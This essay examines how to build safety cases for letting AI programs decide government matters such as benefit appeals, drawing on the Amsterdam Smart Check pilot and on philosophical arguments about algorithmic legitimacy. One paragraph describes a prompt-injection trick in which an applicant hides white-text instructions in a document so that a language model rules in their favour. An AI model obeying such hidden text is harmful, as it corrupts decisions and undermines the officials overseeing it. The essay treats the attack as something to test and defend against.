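A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, the evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the claim is that a program will err in fewer than 3 per cent of next year's benefit appeals, and the evidence is 23 errors in 1,140 of last year's. The argument must include reasons to expect next year's appeals to resemble last year's. If parliament rewrites the rules in April, the error count is still accurate, but it no longer adequately supports the claim.

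Lee and colleagues built a safety case for an Australian government pilot in which the language model GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for public contracts. Reviewing such bids is part of the work that Albania promised to Diella. Because bids have no correct score, Lee's team claimed only that a person and GPT-4o together were no worse than two people. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8 per cent with GPT-4o and 3.0 per cent without it. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

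The claim is sensible, but the evidence is too weak to support it. Two reviewers who both overvalue polished writing will agree and still choose the wrong firm. The sample was also small. If the percentages are shares of bids from two separate samples, the program could be anywhere from 3.5 percentage points better than the human reviewer it replaced to 3.1 points worse. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the program was less than one point worse, a one-sided 5 per cent test would need about 3,600 bids in each group. Lee and colleagues also compared the program's 2.8 per cent inconsistency with a fixed limit of 5 per cent. A program with 4.9 per cent inconsistency would have met that limit despite doing clearly worse than people.

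Officials under pressure can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. Engineers call this paper safety. Feakins and colleagues criticise recent safety cases for advanced AI because they rely mainly on tests around the time of release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the risks throughout the design, not because test planes don't crash. On their view, work on the safety case for a governing program would have to begin before anyone wrote the program and continue until the government retired it. The government could also publish its pass conditions in advance and pay an independent team to argue that the program should not pass.

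### A sequence of tests

The table sets out a safety case for allowing a program to decide benefit appeals in one region for two years. Each stage exposes people to more risk or tests something that earlier stages can't, so the program should pass each one before the next begins.

| Stage | Claim it supports | Pass condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running silently beside officials | The program errs less often than officials | A lower error rate overall and no higher rate for any large group of claimants | Nobody acts on its answers, so nobody changes their behaviour because of them |
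| Randomised use with appeal | It still errs less often when its decisions count | A lower error rate in a random sample of decisions, and reviewers who overturn most wrong ones | Rare or slow harms may not appear during the trial |
| Independent audit | The reported results are true | Auditors reproduce the results from the original records | Auditors may depend on the government for the records |
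| Deliberate manipulation | Claimants and insiders can't secretly change decisions | Skilled attackers change no decision without staff noticing | It covers only the attacks that somebody tried |
| Failure drills | Staff notice faults and contain them | Staff find planted faults before they affect more than a set number of people | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Taking back control | Officials can manage without the program | Officials handle the normal workload by hand for a month | Skills fade, and people who benefit from the program may resist a real handover |

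When the program runs silently, it and an official decide the same appeals. A panel can review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, since the program and the official may make the same mistake. Using the same appeals can also reduce the number needed. If half the program's errors are on appeals that officials also get wrong, about 780 appeals are enough, instead of 1,140 in each group when the program and officials decide different appeals.

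In the next stage, appeals are assigned at random so that managers can't give the program the easy ones. The number of people who appeal again is a poor measure of error, because it also falls when the form gets longer. Auditors therefore need to check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody challenged. When a claimant wins, officials should look for every other case with the same fault, which the Australian government didn't do under Robodebt.

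Human review may not work even if the law requires it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher discusses a European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. He doubts this right is enough, because a reviewer may not understand how the program reached its decision or may have to rely on experts to explain it. A government could test whether reviewers catch errors by planting 100 wrong decisions among real appeals. If reviewers overturned only 40 of them, claimants would have a legal right to appeal but often couldn't get a wrong decision corrected.

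### What happened in Amsterdam

Amsterdam took a welfare program called Smart Check through several of these stages. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the program used 15 pieces of information to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation, and an employee then checked them. When tests revealed bias, the city revised the program, then piloted it on real applications between April and July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city abandoned the system because some bias remained, including against women.

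Journalists also audited Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law barred the city from handing over its records of real applicants. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protected the applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the officials to run the tests correctly on complete data. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a random sample of the records could rely on the officials much less.

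Lighthouse Reports found that internal documents emphasised that the program should avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than human caseworkers. The city was willing to stop when the pilot did not show that the program met these goals. This is good evidence that a pilot on live cases can reveal faults that earlier testing and careful design missed. But it is only one city and one program, and a government that had already dismissed its caseworkers would have found it much harder to stop.

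### Attacks, drills and taking back control

People have a strong motive to manipulate a program that decides their claims. Engel describes an applicant who adds an instruction to a document in white text on a white background. The official sees a blank space, but a language model reads the instruction and may decide in the applicant's favour. Officials are also open to bribes and flattery, so a fair test is whether the program is harder to corrupt than they are. That test should account for scale, because a trick that works on a program may work thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas officials have to be bribed one by one.

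If 300 randomly chosen appeals contain no error, the next one probably won't either. The rule of three doesn't apply to attacks, though, because after 300 attackers fail, the next can study their attempts and try something else. The tests therefore have to continue for as long as the program is in use.

Failure drills can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors staff miss. Suppose managers secretly plant 100 errors, and staff find 60 of them along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, staff found about 60 per cent of the real errors too, so there were about 50 and staff missed about 20.

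To take back control, the government needs a way to switch the program off, staff who still know the rules, records they can read without the program, and a contract that doesn't let the supplier refuse the handover. It should rehearse the handover every year, because a success in the first year shows little about the tenth, when most of the experienced staff may have retired. Danaher warns that human review is also very difficult to introduce once programs that people can't understand dominate an area of government.

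### If machines govern better

If a program passed every stage for one power after another, whether people should let it govern would still depend on what makes a government legitimate. Danaher distinguishes instrumentalists, who judge a procedure by its results, from proceduralists, who judge it by qualities such as whether the people affected can understand it and take part. He combines the two views because judging by results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while judging by procedure alone could justify a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

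Lechterman develops the argument from results by imagining a ruler he calls the algocrat. It has read everything in digital form and knows what citizens want, but it follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. Instrumentalists defend democracy because it tends to protect rights, keep the peace and bring prosperity. If the algocrat did all this better, and engineers had solved its problems with bias and hacking, a consistent instrumentalist would have to accept a moral obligation to hand over power to it.

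Some philosophers instead defend democracy as part of social equality, since giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or worth more than others. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat, an imaginary machine ruler, because the machine is not a member of society and wouldn't enjoy privileges at anyone's expense. That may be true, but a real machine would have owners, programmers and maintenance staff. Danaher points out that deferring to them would replace the problem of rule by algorithm with the problem of rule by an expert elite.

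The argument from results also depends on showing that a program makes better decisions than officials do. A government can show this for appeals, but it can't show it in the same way for choices between hospitals and tax cuts, because people disagree about which choices are better. The argument is therefore strongest for powers that involve the least political choice.

### If people must be able to contest decisions

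Danaher's own argument rests on procedure:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less scope for both.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

He illustrates the second step with Amazon warehouses where a program stores each item wherever there is space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. He fears that government could develop the same way, through a series of reasonable decisions to adopt faster or more accurate systems.

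Danaher argues that because people are moral equals, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that a government uses to coerce them. He therefore rejects the reply that citizens need to know only a program's general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders. They need more than an assurance that the system works, though not every technical detail.

Another reply is that voters already defer to experts and can't follow most of what their governments do. Danaher accepts this but considers it a compromise that people should improve on if they can, and he warns that data-mining could widen the gap between experts and citizens. His standard is still so demanding that much of existing government would fail it. If a program is judged by comparison with a human official, it has to be easier to contest than the official, whose reasons may also be hidden. Engel notes that the human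 brain is at least as opaque as a language model, but that people have had thousands of years of practice dealing with one another.

Supporters of algorithms can also defend them on procedural grounds. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build the same bias into a program, but he accepts that a carefully designed system might be fairer than the officials it replaces.

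The second step of Danaher's argument is also less certain for some programs than for others. He attributes the loss of understanding to secrecy, to programs that derive their own rules from data, and to systems built on top of other systems. A government could avoid much of this by using a short published rule that anyone can apply by hand, though such a rule might be less accurate. If parliament had passed the rule and claimants could appeal to a court, little of his objection would remain. The objection would still apply fully to the algocrat, because nobody could check its reasons.

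### Whether people value a say for itself

Even if citizens could understand and contest everything the algocrat did, they would not have made its laws themselves. Lechterman reports the view that people would feel alienated from a world they hadn't made, even if it served their interests. He thinks it is unclear how much this concern matters, and that many people might accept the loss in return for much less injustice.

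Engel describes an experiment that he ran with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale on how much people will pay to influence where their taxes go. Participants, mostly students, earned money through a tedious task and owed 30 per cent of it in tax, which went to one of ten organisations chosen at random. They could pay a small amount for some influence over the choice. In one version the most popular organisation received everything, in another the three most popular shared the money, and in a third each organisation's share grew with its votes.

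The more influence a version gave participants, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. The researchers concluded that people had mainly paid to direct the money where they wanted it, rather than to have a say for its own sake, since most believed, correctly, that others would vote for organisations they themselves found acceptable.

That conclusion supports the argument from results only weakly, because the alternative to voting was a lottery. To isolate the value of having a say, an experimenter would have to offer people a choice between a vote and a program certain to choose the organisation they preferred. If they would pay 40 cents to replace the lottery with a vote but only 10 cents to replace the program with one, having a say would be worth about 10 cents to them. Dietvorst's experiments on adjustable forecasts count against the argument, since people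 seemed to value even slight control over a model. Neither the lottery experiment nor Dietvorst's experiments involved a decision with lasting consequences for the participants, such as the closure of a local school.

### Whether public trust counts

Public trust is poor evidence that a system is adequate. Participants in the forecasting experiments expected far too much of a model before they saw its results, and a government could have measured their trust at that point and called the model a success. Trust may reflect how well a system works if people have studied its record, but then others can study the record directly instead of relying on that trust.

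Trust matters in practice because a tax system fails if people stop paying. According to Engel, compliance depends most on how people feel the authorities have treated them or those close to them. A program that made people feel badly treated could therefore lose tax revenue even if every bill was correct. A randomised trial would measure that loss as part of the system's results, so no separate test of trust would be needed.

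Making public trust a formal condition would give governments the wrong incentive. Engel notes that managing public perception is a classic government task and that AI can help by tailoring messages to individuals. A ministry that needed 60 per cent of people to trust its program might find advertising cheaper than correcting errors. The condition could also block a good system, since people who have had no chance to see its record are right to be cautious.

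Authorisation is a better condition than trust. A parliament can vote to grant a power for two years and refuse to renew it, and citizens can hold its members responsible. People who distrust a program can still accept that parliament had the right to introduce it, much as voters accept a government they opposed. But a majority can authorise a system whose errors harm a minority. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. The prospect of a right to appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change the fundamental rejection among those affected. Claimants need that right whether or not it makes them trust the program, because an appeal can correct a wrong decision.

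Surveys would still be useful for checking whether people's trust matches the program's reliability. Suppose its published error rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent after an update. If trust among claimants falls, the published figures are probably reaching them. If trust stays the same, a government should find out whether claimants have seen the figures, and whether they would notice a worse failure.
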